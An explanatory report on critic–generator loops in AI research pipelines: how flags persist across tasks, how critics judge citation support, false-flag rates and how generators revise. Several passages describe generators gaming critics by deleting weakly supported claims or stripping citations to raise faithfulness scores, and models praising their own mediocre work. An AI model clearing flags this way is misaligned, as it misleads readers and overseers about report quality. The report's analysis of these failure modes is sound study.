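# Feedback loops between critic and generator models, and how flagged inputs change later processing

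## What is a critic–generator loop, and where can a flag take effect?

In a critic–generator loop, one AI model, the generator, produces an output, and a second model or program, the critic, judges it and returns a verdict, a score or written comments. The generator then revises the output using that feedback, and the cycle repeats until the critic passes the work or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. Developers use such loops for code, web design, question answering and research reports. A flag is a critic's mark that an output, a claim or an input needs different treatment. The most visible effect of a flag is a changed draft. A flag can also determine which model handles the request next, and it can stay in effect after the task ends and change how the pipeline handles other people's requests weeks later.

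In a pipeline that writes cited research reports, for example, the generator searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a draft that cites a source for every factual claim. The critic checks that each cited source exists and reads it to see whether it supports the claim. Flagged claims go to a reviser, which in most systems is the generator again under a different prompt. A router, which may be a model or a few lines of code, determines whether the request goes to the same generator, another model, a search tool or a person next. A store keeps whatever the pipeline carries from one report to the next, such as notes on past mistakes.

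*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's agent platform, shows a loop of this kind working on a one-page brief about the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The writer had to cover seven topics and could cite at most six sources, each with a verbatim quotation. The grader ran on the same model with the same tools, but it saw only the brief and a rubric (a list of criteria), never the writer's reasoning. It rejected the first draft for two reasons. The passage on demand charges (fees for peak power use) gave no figure, and the brief cited a news site for the net loss of the charging operator EVgo, although the rubric required the company's annual or quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. The second draft added the figure and cited a document on the regulator's own site, but the grader rejected it because the document was a press release that EVgo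 had filed as an exhibit. The third draft cited the annual report and passed, about thirteen minutes after the start.

This is a single run from a vendor's tutorial, and the critic's last verdict was lenient. The rubric required a quoted passage that supports the claim, but for the net loss, the final brief quotes the heading of the income statement, which gives the table's name and the years but not the loss. Passing a faulty output is called a false acceptance, and flagging a sound one is called a false flag.

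### The loop in symbols

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, write one round of revision as follows:

y_(t+1) ~ π( · | x, y_t, v_t, h_t)

Here x is the task, which for the research pipeline means the customer's request and its instructions. The draft after t revisions is y_t, so y_0 is the first draft. The critic's report on that draft is v_t, and h_t is the history of earlier drafts and reports still in the generator's context. The generator's revision policy, π, gives the probability of each possible next draft, given the four inputs to the right of the bar. The tilde means that the generator samples the next draft, y_(t+1), from those probabilities, so the same inputs can yield different drafts on different runs.

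The report v_t can be brief or detailed. In *SciDER* (2026), a system that automates data-centred research, the critic returns a verdict of "pass" or "revise", along with a confidence between 0 and 1 and a repair instruction for each of three aspects of the work. Designers also choose how much history each model keeps. For the charging brief, the writer worked in one continuous session, while a new grader reread the whole document each round with no memory of earlier rounds.

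Apart from chance, a flag can influence a later draft only through the terms of this formula. It can appear in the current report v_t or remain in the history h_t. It can enter x if a stored note becomes part of the instructions for a new task. It can also change π if the router substitutes another model or if training alters the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The loop state is everything the loop carries forward in these ways, including drafts, critiques, thresholds, account flags and trained weights.

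### When the loop stops

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, treat the stopping condition as the structural difference between two loop designs. Their "Generator-Critic" stops once the work is judged good enough, while their "Self-Heal Loop" continues until a deterministic external check, such as a software test suite, succeeds.

Jiang and colleagues built a deterministic critic, a program that counts words, looks for required or forbidden terms and reports every remaining violation. A draft succeeds only if it satisfies all constraints at once, and the loop stops at the first such draft or after eight revisions. The same draft always gets the same verdict, so a pass means the same thing in every round. Many runs used all eight revisions without success. The critic checks only these constraints, so a text with exactly the right number of words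 can still be wrong.

A judgement can cover qualities that no program measures, but its standard is less consistent. In March 2026 Anthropic described a loop for web design in which an evaluator scored pages for design quality, originality, craft and functionality over 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose, yet the engineer who built the loop regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The engineer had separated the evaluator from the generator because models that graded their own work praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator was also lenient, but it was much easier to tune to be sceptical.

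The research pipeline uses both kinds of check. A short program could test whether a page loads and contains a quoted string, but deciding whether the passage supports the claim takes judgement. In the charging brief, a model did all three checks.

A loop can also stop in a third way, by running out of rounds. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the same grading feature, the limit is three rounds by default and twenty at most. A loop that reaches its limit can end with the result "max_iterations_reached" instead of "satisfied", which leaves the customer with a draft that the critic never passed. An operator who logs only that the loop ended can't tell these drafts from approved ones.

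### Origins in 2023

Three papers from 2023 established most of this pattern. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model with three prompts to write a draft, give feedback on it and refine it. The method needed no training, kept all earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt, and ran for at most four rounds. Across seven tasks, it beat single-pass generation by about 20 percentage points on average. It gained almost nothing in mathematics, where GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1% and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critic was the weak point, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points.

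In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model ran a web search or executed code before commenting, and included the results in its critique. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's F1 score, which measures the overlap between an answer and the reference answer, rose from 64.3 to 74.9 with search and only to 67.3 without it. On school mathematics, an older model, text-davinci-003, improved from 70.1% to 72.2% when it could run code, and fell to 68.3% when it had to critique unaided. These models are long obsolete, but the comparisons isolate the tool's contribution because the prompts stayed the same. *OpenScholar* (2024) later combined drafting, self-feedback and renewed retrieval in a system that answers scientific questions with citations from a collection of 45 million papers.

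The third paper, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), carries feedback from one attempt to the next. An Actor model attempts a task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns the score and the record of the attempt into written advice, which the Actor reads when it tries again. The Actor's weights don't change, and the memory usually holds only one to three pieces of advice. In a text simulation of household chores, the method completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving around the sixth or seventh round. Here the advice was used for new attempts at the same task, but a pipeline that stores it for longer can also apply it to different tasks.

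### Three time scales

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey methods that improve AI agents through feedback in words. They sort these methods by when the feedback acts and what it modifies, and point out that the same feedback can have fundamentally different effects depending on when a system uses it. They count memory as an extension of feedback within a single episode. For the study of drift, memory should have its own time scale, because a stored note can change how a system treats other inputs while its weights stay fixed. The grader's objection to EVgo's press release can illustrate all three time scales, although in the published run it acted only on the first.

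Within one task, the objection is part of v_1, the critique of the second draft. The writer revises, and the objection stays in the history for any further round. A router could instead pass the claim to a person or to another model. When a flag causes another model, usually a less capable one, to handle the request, this is called a fallback. Once the task is over, the generator no longer sees the drafts, critiques and routing decisions. The finished report remains, and perhaps a log, but the same unchanged model handles the next customer's request.

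Notes saved in the store carry over from one task to the next. Suppose the pipeline saves a note that financial figures must come from annual or quarterly filings, not press releases. A month later, a generator writing a report about airlines reads the note before it writes y_0, so the note shapes the first draft before the critic has flagged anything in that report. The working context has reset and the weights are the same, but the note stays in the store until someone edits or deletes it.

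*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) describes such a store, built to keep critiques after the context ends. The model rewrites a specific complaint as a general principle, saves it in a text file, and consults the files before later tasks. On a sequence of twelve mixed writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with this memory and 0.52 without memory or feedback. The test was small, and another Claude model did the scoring.

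Commercial platforms now sell both scales together. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes the grader from the charging brief alongside "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises an agent's memory. The documentation for dreaming, Anthropic's *Dreams*, specifies that the process writes a new memory store and leaves the old one unmodified, so an operator can inspect the new store and discard it.

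The information that persists across tasks can be a number or a mark on an account, as well as text. After a run of bad citations, an operator might tighten the threshold at which the critic flags a claim, or mark a customer's account so that all its requests get stricter checks. Neither change records the original objection, so its origin is harder to recognise than that of a written note.

A flag can change the model's weights through training. The rejected draft and the corrected version can form a preference pair, a training example that makes the model more likely to produce text like the correction than text like the rejected draft. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that creates a pair only when the verifier's feedback has led the generator from an incorrect solution to a correct one. The changed weights affect every later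 request, even if the drafts and notes are deleted. An operator can't remove one flag's effect from the weights the way they can delete a note, and would have to restore an earlier saved version of the model or retrain it.

Changes made through training can be fast. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on real use and reports a new version every five hours. Training also passes on the critic's faults. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a generator that learns from one paired reviewer adopts the reviewer's biases as its objective, so the two can agree more without the output becoming more correct.

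### Input classes and drift

An input class is a group of inputs that share a feature, such as a topic, a language, a type of source or an account. Requests for reports on company finances form one class, and requests in Portuguese form another. A flag on a single claim affects a whole class whenever what the system keeps from it is more general than the claim. The note about press releases mentions neither EVgo nor chargers, so it applies to every report that gives a company's results.

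Drift is a change over time in how a pipeline handles comparable inputs, and it shows up as a pattern across many requests. If customers ask about listed companies in March and young private firms in June, the June reports will cite fewer annual filings even if the pipeline has not changed, so this difference is not drift. Chance differences between two drafts are not drift either, since a generator that samples its text can answer the same request differently each time.

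Feedback is meant to change how a system handles later tasks, so that it stops repeating its errors. Such changes produced the rise from 0.52 to 0.78 in Gallego's test. But the same note that improves a report on EVgo can harm one on a private firm that files no public accounts. A press release may be the best source available for that firm, and a generator that follows the note will leave out a sound figure. The original flag was correct, and the harm comes from applying its lesson too widely. The critic's pass rate would not reveal this, because the critic has nothing to flag when a figure is left out. An operator has to check the reports on such firms directly and count omissions as well as errors.

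## How does a critic judge that a claim is weakly supported, and how often is it wrong?

A critic that checks support usually splits the text into separate claims, matches each claim to its sources, fetches those sources and assigns a verdict. A mistake at any step can produce a false flag, so the critic can flag a sound claim even when the model that assigns the verdict correctly interprets the text it receives.

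### From report to verdict

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) apply these steps in Mr Dre, a test suite for AI agents that write research reports. A model reads the report section by section and lists its atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can be checked separately. Each claim has to make sense in isolation, so the model replaces "the company", for example, with the company's name. It leaves out opinions, advice and hypotheticals, and records the web address of every source the report cites for each claim.

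A program then downloads the cited pages. To save money, a small model (GPT-4.1-nano) shortens each page to about a fifth of its length, keeping whatever is relevant to the claims. A larger model (GPT-4.1-mini) compares each claim with the shortened text and gives one of three verdicts. "Supported" means that the source clearly supports the claim, and "contradictory" means that the source conflicts with it. "Insufficient" covers weak support, missing key evidence, a source on another subject, and a page with no usable content. Because the larger model receives only the shortened text, it will flag a sound claim if the only sentence supporting it was cut.

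Matching claims to sources is harder than it looks, since few writers repeat a citation after every sentence. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for expert-level reports, give the example of a report that cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%. The next sentence credits the layering of different semiconductor materials and has no citation. DEER's critic works out which earlier sentences a claim depends on and lets the claim inherit their citations:

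V(s_i) = C(s_i) ∪ C(s_k) for every k in R(s_i)

The critic checks the sources cited in a sentence and those cited in the earlier sentences it depends on. It treats these inherited citations only as possible support, and marks the claim "not supported" unless the evidence confirms it. If the critic picks the wrong earlier sentence, it is therefore likely to flag a claim that is actually supported.

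The verdict also depends on how much of the source the critic reads. In the charging brief, a critic that reads only the quoted heading should judge the support for EVgo's net loss insufficient, while one that reads the whole filing would find the loss and pass the claim.

### Faithfulness and groundedness

Mr Dre computes two scores from the verdicts. Let E be the set of all claims in a report, E_cited the claims with at least one citation, and S the claims the judge found supported. Vertical bars stand for the number of claims in a set.

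citation faithfulness = |S| / |E_cited|

claim groundedness = |S| / |E|

Faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources support. Groundedness is the share of all claims that are both cited and supported, so every uncited claim lowers it. OpenAI's deep research agent wrote reports on 101 general research questions that averaged 73.3 claims, of which 29.5 were cited and 20.4 were supported. The reports' faithfulness scores averaged 63.6%, and their groundedness scores averaged 28.8%. An agent could raise its faithfulness without changing its groundedness by deleting the citation from a weakly supported claim.

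A contradicted claim lowers both scores as much as a claim with insufficient evidence does. The scores also measure support rather than truth, since an uncited claim can be correct and a page can support a false one. Chen and colleagues use them mainly to compare reports before and after revision. Their judge agreed with human annotators 96% of the time on whether reports covered the required topics, but that test did not include the support verdicts.

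### Finer grades of support

A single "insufficient" label hides differences that matter to whoever has to act on it. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, built a critic for scientific papers that uses four statuses:

- Supported: the evidence is enough to back the claim.
- Flawed: the critic has found an error that no reasonable explanation would remove.
- Questioned: the critic has a specific concern that the authors might be able to answer, or the evidence on each side is equally strong.
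- Unverified: the critic has too little evidence to decide.

In its advice to the human reviewer, FactReview states the problem with a Flawed claim outright, phrases a Questioned claim as a question for the authors, and names the missing material for an Unverified one.

The critic FactReview gathers evidence from the literature, the paper's derivations and, where possible, runs of the paper's code. One paper it reviewed described a system that generates 3D city scenes controlled by a text instruction. FactReview ran the code with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district" and found that the program passed the same descriptions to the renderer each time, so it marked the claim that the text controls the scene Questioned. A baseline that assessed the paper in a single model call, without running the code, marked the same claim Supported.

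FactReview also defines how much evidence is enough. The lenient setting requires at least one of the checks that apply to a claim to find sufficient support, the standard setting requires at least two thirds of them to, and the strict setting requires all of them to. A claim with support from one check out of three passes only the lenient setting.

A claim can also be weakly supported when each source backs part of it but the whole claim goes further than the sources do. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. Their critic, SmoothScore, extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, it searches every cited document twice, once for supporting evidence and once for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. It then groups the findings by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1 to 5.

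In effect, the scale measures how much repair a conclusion needs. A score of 1 means no smoothing, 3 or more means material smoothing, and 4 or more means severe smoothing. The top score also covers claims with no support at all. In a report on how neural networks can learn new tasks while keeping old knowledge, one conclusion was that protection of old knowledge should be soft and "not permanently frozen". It scored 4, and the judge wrote that it needed to be reworded because the cited documents also showed that hard freezing can work. A later version that allowed both approaches scored 1.

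Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more. On the largest set, 65 questions about AI research, the share was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. This is partly because the agents had not read their sources. Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited, and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match each claim to its evidence, the share fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna.

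Those percentages come from the critic, which is imprecise. On a sample of 73 claims, its score matched a human annotator's exactly 56% of the time and came within one point 93% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other about as often, at 58% and 96%. But when the critic gave a claim 3 or more, flagging material smoothing, the annotator agreed only 62% of the time, in part because the line between a firm conclusion and an overconfident one is a matter of judgement.

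### When the critic can't open a source

One line in a critic's instructions can create false flags for a whole class of inputs. Mr Dre's judge must return "insufficient" when the fetched text is only a "page not found" message. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares research reports in pairs, gives its critic the instruction "Failed acquisition is not contradiction."

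Neither Mr Dre nor CompareDR treats an unreachable page as a contradiction. Mr Dre gives an unreachable page the same verdict as weak support and lowers the scores by the same amount for both. CompareDR has a separate "partial" status for sources that support only part of a claim, and its judge is supposed to leave a score unchanged when the evidence is inconclusive. It also judges the citation and the fact separately. If the cited source leaves the question open, the critic can search for other evidence about the fact, but that evidence can't improve the verdict on the citation.

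When a sound claim cites a paywalled article, the program that fetches the page may get only a login notice or an abstract without the relevant figure. Mr Dre's judge then flags the claim. CompareDR's critic would instead leave the citation unresolved and look for another page that reports the same result. If it finds one, it can mark the fact as supported.

When a cited page has been deleted, Mr Dre's flag is partly justified, because a reader can't follow the link either. But the flag attaches to the claim, so a generator that receives it may remove a true statement that only needed a new link. CompareDR's separate verdicts would record the problem with the citation without casting doubt on the fact.

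A very recent source is not a problem if the page opens, because both critics are instructed to judge from the supplied text rather than from memory. If the page does not open, a further search may find nothing, because few other pages will have covered the event yet. Mr Dre would then flag the claim, while CompareDR would leave it unresolved. Under Mr Dre's rule, reports that draw on subscription journals or breaking news would therefore get more flags than equally accurate reports based on older, open pages.

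A critic that follows the lenient rule and excuses every failed fetch will also excuse fabricated citations, because an invented source can't be opened either. FactReview reduces this problem for academic references by looking up each one in scholarly databases. A real paper has a record there even if it is behind a paywall, and the critic marks a reference with no matching record as possibly fabricated. Ordinary web pages have no equivalent database, although an archived copy can sometimes show that a page existed.

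A model may not follow the rule even when it is written into the prompt. When Wu and colleagues audited their own critic, they still found cases where it had lowered a score because sources were inaccessible. Yue and colleagues measured a similar problem with FactReview, in which a model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and a program then assigns the status by fixed rules. When a model assigned the status instead, given the same evidence and the complete rules, the false acceptance rate rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. An operator can avoid relying on the model to follow the rule by having a program detect failed fetches and give them a separate label before the claim reaches the judge.

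### How many flags are right?

The share of flags that are correct depends on both the critic and how common unsupported claims are. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, of which 80 are unsupported. The critic catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the other 920. The table compares this with a class of inputs in which the critic wrongly flags 25% of the supported claims. The numbers are invented.

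| | 10% false-flag rate | 25% false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 80 | 80 |
| Correct flags | 64 | 64 |
| False flags | 92 | 230 |
| All flags | 156 | 294 |
| Share of flags that are right | 41% | 22% |

In general, if p is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of those that the critic catches, and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

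Unreachable sources alone could account for the difference between the two columns. Suppose that the fetcher can't open the source for one sound claim in six, and that the critic flags all of these. It also flags 10% of the remaining five sixths, which brings the total to 25% of sound claims. (Its catch rate would rise slightly as well, to 83%, because it would flag every unsupported claim with an unreachable source.)

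An operator who assumes that the critic is equally accurate for every class of claims will misread its results. The critic flags 29.4% of claims in the class with more false flags. The true rate of unsupported claims is p = (F − f) / (c − f), where F is the share of all claims flagged, f is the share of supported claims flagged, and c is the share of unsupported claims flagged. If the operator wrongly uses 10% for f in this class, the formula gives 28% instead of 8%. The class then looks more than three times as faulty as it is, which could lead the operator to check it more strictly and collect still more flags.

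The same critic's flags are much more reliable when faults are common. If 36% of claims were unsupported, 82% of its flags would be right. Flags therefore become less reliable as the generator repairs faults. Suppose the generator repairs all 64 correctly flagged claims and introduces no new faults, leaving 16 unsupported claims in the next draft. At the original error rates, the critic would make about 13 correct flags and 98 false ones, so only 12% of its flags would be right. The real figure might be lower still, since the critic has already missed the remaining faults once.

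### Measured error rates

FactReview has the most detailed measurements of these errors. Annotators marked 4,033 claims from 300 scientific papers as Supported and 3,050 as Flawed or Questioned. FactReview labelled 6.8% of the Flawed or Questioned claims as Supported, a false-acceptance rate that Yue and colleagues call "false support". The rate was 15.3% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same instructions, and 29.6% for the single-call baseline.

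FactReview also labelled 77.6% of the sound claims Supported. The other 22.4% include claims that it left Unverified or never extracted, so its false-flag rate is at most 22.4%. The lenient setting raised the share of sound claims it passed to 84.7%, but false acceptance rose to 10.4%.

The reference labels are open to dispute, because two annotators working independently on 500 claims agreed on 82.6% of them. FactReview's software also proposed the candidate claims, which may have favoured its extraction method, although the annotators removed invalid claims and added missing ones.

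*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) reports much higher error rates on reasoning problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and finance. It compared nine ways of checking answers from two open models of 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, on 300 problems. Some checks relied on the model's own written critique, while others ran code, applied fixed formatting rules, combined several methods or used a second model. The rates of false acceptance (wrong answers marked correct, which the paper calls "false positives") ranged from 76% to 98%.

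These figures are a poor measure of how well each check separates right answers from wrong ones. Huang describes the rate both as a share of problems and as a share of wrong answers, so the denominator is unclear. Partly correct answers count as wrong. About 80% of the answers earned no credit, so if the denominator is the answers that passed, a check that approved everything would score roughly 80%. Even the version that used the correct answers scored 87%, which would make no sense if the rate measured only the quality of the check.

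A separate pilot in the same study gives clearer evidence that models of that generation were poor critics of their own work. Of 100 passages in which the models reviewed their reasoning, 90 were stock statements that nothing was wrong. ChatGPT's feedback on maths problems in the 2023 Self-Refine experiments was similar. The reviews changed the answer in 1 of the pilot's 120 runs.

Newer models still have difficulty judging evidence. For CompareDR, one human reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports and chose the better report, or a tie, overall and on each of five qualities. The critic, which ran on GPT-5.5, agreed with the reviewer's overall choice for 69 pairs (86%). On quality of evidence, it agreed for only 47 (59%), the lowest agreement among the five qualities. With only one reviewer, some of these disagreements may be the reviewer's mistakes.

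Checking external sources corrected individual scores. One report described the operating temperatures of a device that removes alcohol from wine, but cited a study of a different technology. The critic lowered the score after reading the study. Across the 80 pairs, however, the critic agreed with the reviewer's overall choice equally often with and without the results of these checks.

Some variation in verdicts is random. Wu and colleagues had three models score reports twice on a five-point scale, with identical inputs. GPT-5.5 repeated its exact score 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88% and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash 81%. So a single changed verdict on an unchanged claim is weak evidence that anything in the pipeline has drifted.

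### Differences between input classes

FactReview's results show that the same critic can have different error rates on different kinds of paper. In papers accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it passed 4.4% of the faulty claims and 78.5% of the sound ones. The figures were 8.4% and 72.0% for AI-generated papers, and 9.5% and 74.2% for papers from the journal *Nature Communications*.

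In the AI-generated and journal papers, the critic passed more faulty claims and fewer sound ones than in the conference papers. Changing its threshold can't fix this, because that reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The critic would need better evidence or better judgement for those papers.

The gaps between research areas are smaller. On computer vision papers, FactReview accepted 8.2% of faulty claims and 76.3% of sound ones. On language papers, it accepted 6.3% and 79.8%. Codex also did worse on vision than on language by both measures, which suggests that vision papers are harder to check and that the gap is not specific to FactReview. But each area had only 18 papers, and the *Nature Communications* group had 26. Claims from the same paper tend to be hard to check for the same reasons, so a few unusual papers could produce gaps of this size.

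FactReview's breakdown does not cover language or writing style. CompareDR contains 20 tasks in Chinese and 20 in English, but it draws the two sets from different mixtures of older benchmarks. One benchmark supplied 15 of the Chinese tasks and 7 of the English ones, while another supplied 12 English tasks and no Chinese ones. Wu and colleagues point out that a difference between the two sets could therefore come from the tasks instead of the language.

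A report's writing style can affect how well a critic matches its claims to sources. Suppose two reports make the same claims from the same sources, but one cites a source after every sentence and the other only once per paragraph. In Mr Dre, every claim extracted without a citation lowers groundedness, so the second report could score far worse. DEER's inherited citations should narrow the gap. To test a critic for this effect, an operator can take reports whose claims people have already verified, change only the citation style or the language, and compare how many claims the critic flags in each version.

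## What does a flag do to the next draft?

A flag marks a problem with a claim, but the response is up to the generator. In the charging brief, the writer responded to the flags on EVgo's net loss by changing the citation. Several other changes could also have cleared the flags.

| Response | What it could mean for EVgo's net loss | Result for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Find evidence | Open the annual report, check the figure and quote the line that gives it | A figure the reader can verify |
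| Change the citation | Cite the annual report without checking that it gives the same figure | A better-looking source for an unchecked figure |
| Weaken the wording | Write only that EVgo "has reported losses" | A true statement without the number |
| Delete the claim | Leave out the loss | No sign that the company loses money |
| Leave it | Keep the sentence and its source | No harm if the flag was false, but otherwise the fault remains |

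A generator should weaken a flagged claim if the evidence for it is limited and delete it if it is false. But a critic that checks only the claims left in the draft can't distinguish repairing a claim from deleting it. Suppose a report makes 40 cited claims and its sources support 30 of them. Citation faithfulness rises from 75% to 100% whether the generator finds good evidence for the other ten or deletes them, but deleting them removes a quarter of the report's claims.

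False flags make deletion more harmful. In the earlier example, where 41% of flags were right, deleting every flagged claim would remove 92 sound claims along with 64 unsupported ones. The charging brief's grader would probably detect the loss of a whole topic, but it could easily miss the loss of a single figure that the rubric didn't require.

### Following exact feedback

A flag can be correct and complete and still not lead to a repair. Jiang and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. Their critic was the program described earlier, which reports every remaining violation, so no failure could come from a wrong or missing flag. They gave 19 models 480 tasks in each of three families, with up to eight revisions per task:

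- Exact-length tasks set a word count and a few words or phrases that the text must contain. The feedback states how many words to add or delete and which phrases are missing.
- Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, to stand in set positions or to end particular sentences.
- Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

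Success rates, averaged over the three families, ran from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small open model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Size did not determine the order. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 75.8%, about the same as the much newer GLM-5.2. The exact-length tasks show how much of this success came from revision:

| Exact-length tasks solved | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 |
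|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

The gap in success between models came from how they revised rather than from the quality of their first drafts. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had different models revise the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. When revising its own drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76.2% of tasks, while three other open models of similar size succeeded on 12.9% to 33.8% using those same drafts. Llama did even better with the other models' drafts, succeeding on 81.2% to 85.4% of tasks.

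Some models barely respond to the size of the requested change. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues kept a draft fixed and varied only how many words they asked the model to add or remove. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change in length was zero for every request between cutting ten words and adding twenty.

Failed runs also tended to get stuck. Between 79% and 90% of them, depending on the family, repeated an earlier draft character for character. About half of the failed lexical runs and 71% of the failed compositional ones ended with three identical drafts in a row. When Jiang and colleagues extended 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, and 10 of those were Llama's.

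A model may repeat itself because it sees its old drafts in the prompt and copies them. Jiang and colleagues took runs of Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with the full history and once with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback. Removing the history raised the chance that the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. But the final success rate rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5.0 points for GLM, to 8.3%. In other models and tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition more likely. Clearing the context is easy to try when a loop stalls, but the run usually still fails.

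The near-perfect frontier scores show that the best models of mid-2026 can follow complete, correct and measurable feedback until they meet every constraint, so acting on such feedback is no longer the bottleneck for them. The scores do not show that the text stayed accurate, since a generator could reach the required length by cutting the qualification that made a sentence true. A generator can also always meet a word count, but if the flag is "this source does not support the claim", there may be no better source.

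### Flags that point to the fault but not the answer

Most critics can't give feedback as exact as a word count. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each response against a checklist of about ten items, and a response passed only if it satisfied all of them. The models were told which items they had failed in one condition and had to find the faults themselves in the other.

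| Responses that passed | First draft | Fifth draft, no feedback | Fifth draft, failed items listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Most of the difficulty was in identifying what to fix. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist, without being told which items it had failed, its final pass rate rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. In another test, Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of the items. The models fixed what the feedback mentioned but had trouble with the rest, so a fault that the critic misses is likely to remain through every round.

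These results may overstate how much the feedback loop helps. Models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed item can reveal part of the answer. The same checklist also provided both the feedback and the final score.

Results were worse when the feedback withheld the answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) let models retry questions up to ten times. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the error without stating that answer. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a model would reach if it used all the valid feedback. On competition mathematics, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points short of that.

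Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, failed to use clear, accurate feedback in between 62.8% and 100% of its remaining errors. Most of the other errors came from bad feedback. The 100% figures rest on small samples, since the mathematics set has only 30 problems. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. Confidence and familiarity with the topic did not explain this, and different models got stuck on different questions. Forcing the models to avoid their previous wrong answers helped but did not eliminate the problem. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

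The two experiments suggest that the content of a flag matters as much as its accuracy. "Add a figure for demand charges" specifies what the next draft must contain. A flag like "The source does not support this claim" is harder to resolve because the generator has to find new evidence or rethink the claim. Deleting the claim is easier and also clears the flag.

The effect of a flag also depends on the model that revises the draft. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave the same critiques to larger and smaller revisers on a writing benchmark. The larger revisers followed the critiques more closely and improved their drafts more. A judge rated a larger critic's critiques more highly, but the resulting revisions were hardly better on average. Kim and colleagues also point out that a capable model can improve a draft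 without following the critique, so a better second draft does not prove that the flag was useful.

### Damage outside the flagged passage

A revision can fix the flagged fault but harm the rest of the report. Chen and colleagues measured both effects on 266 research questions in Mr Dre, the test suite for research agents described earlier. They tested five agents from 2025: OpenAI's deep research agent (the o4-mini version), Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research running on GPT-4.1 models, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, and DR Tulu, an open research model.

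Each agent wrote a report and revised it after one of three kinds of feedback. Content feedback identified one requirement from the question's rubric that the report had not met. Format feedback was a request for a change in presentation, such as bullet points or a summary. Reflection feedback was only an instruction to reflect on the report and revise it.

The incorporation rate measures how often the revision did what the feedback asked. It was between 90% and 94% for content feedback and between 86% and 99% for format feedback. The break rate is the share of previously satisfied requirements that a revision makes worse. A judge scores each requirement i in draft t as s_i,t, which is 0 if the report does not cover it, 0.5 if it covers it partly and 1 if it covers it fully. Then:

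break rate = (number of i with s_i,t−1 > 0 and s_i,t < s_i,t−1) / (number of i with s_i,t−1 > 0)

A fall from full to partial coverage counts as a break, just as a complete loss does.

| Break rate | Reflection | Content | Format | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.9% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 19.8% |
| Perplexity | 20.5% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.5% |
| LangChain | 8.5% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 23.7% |
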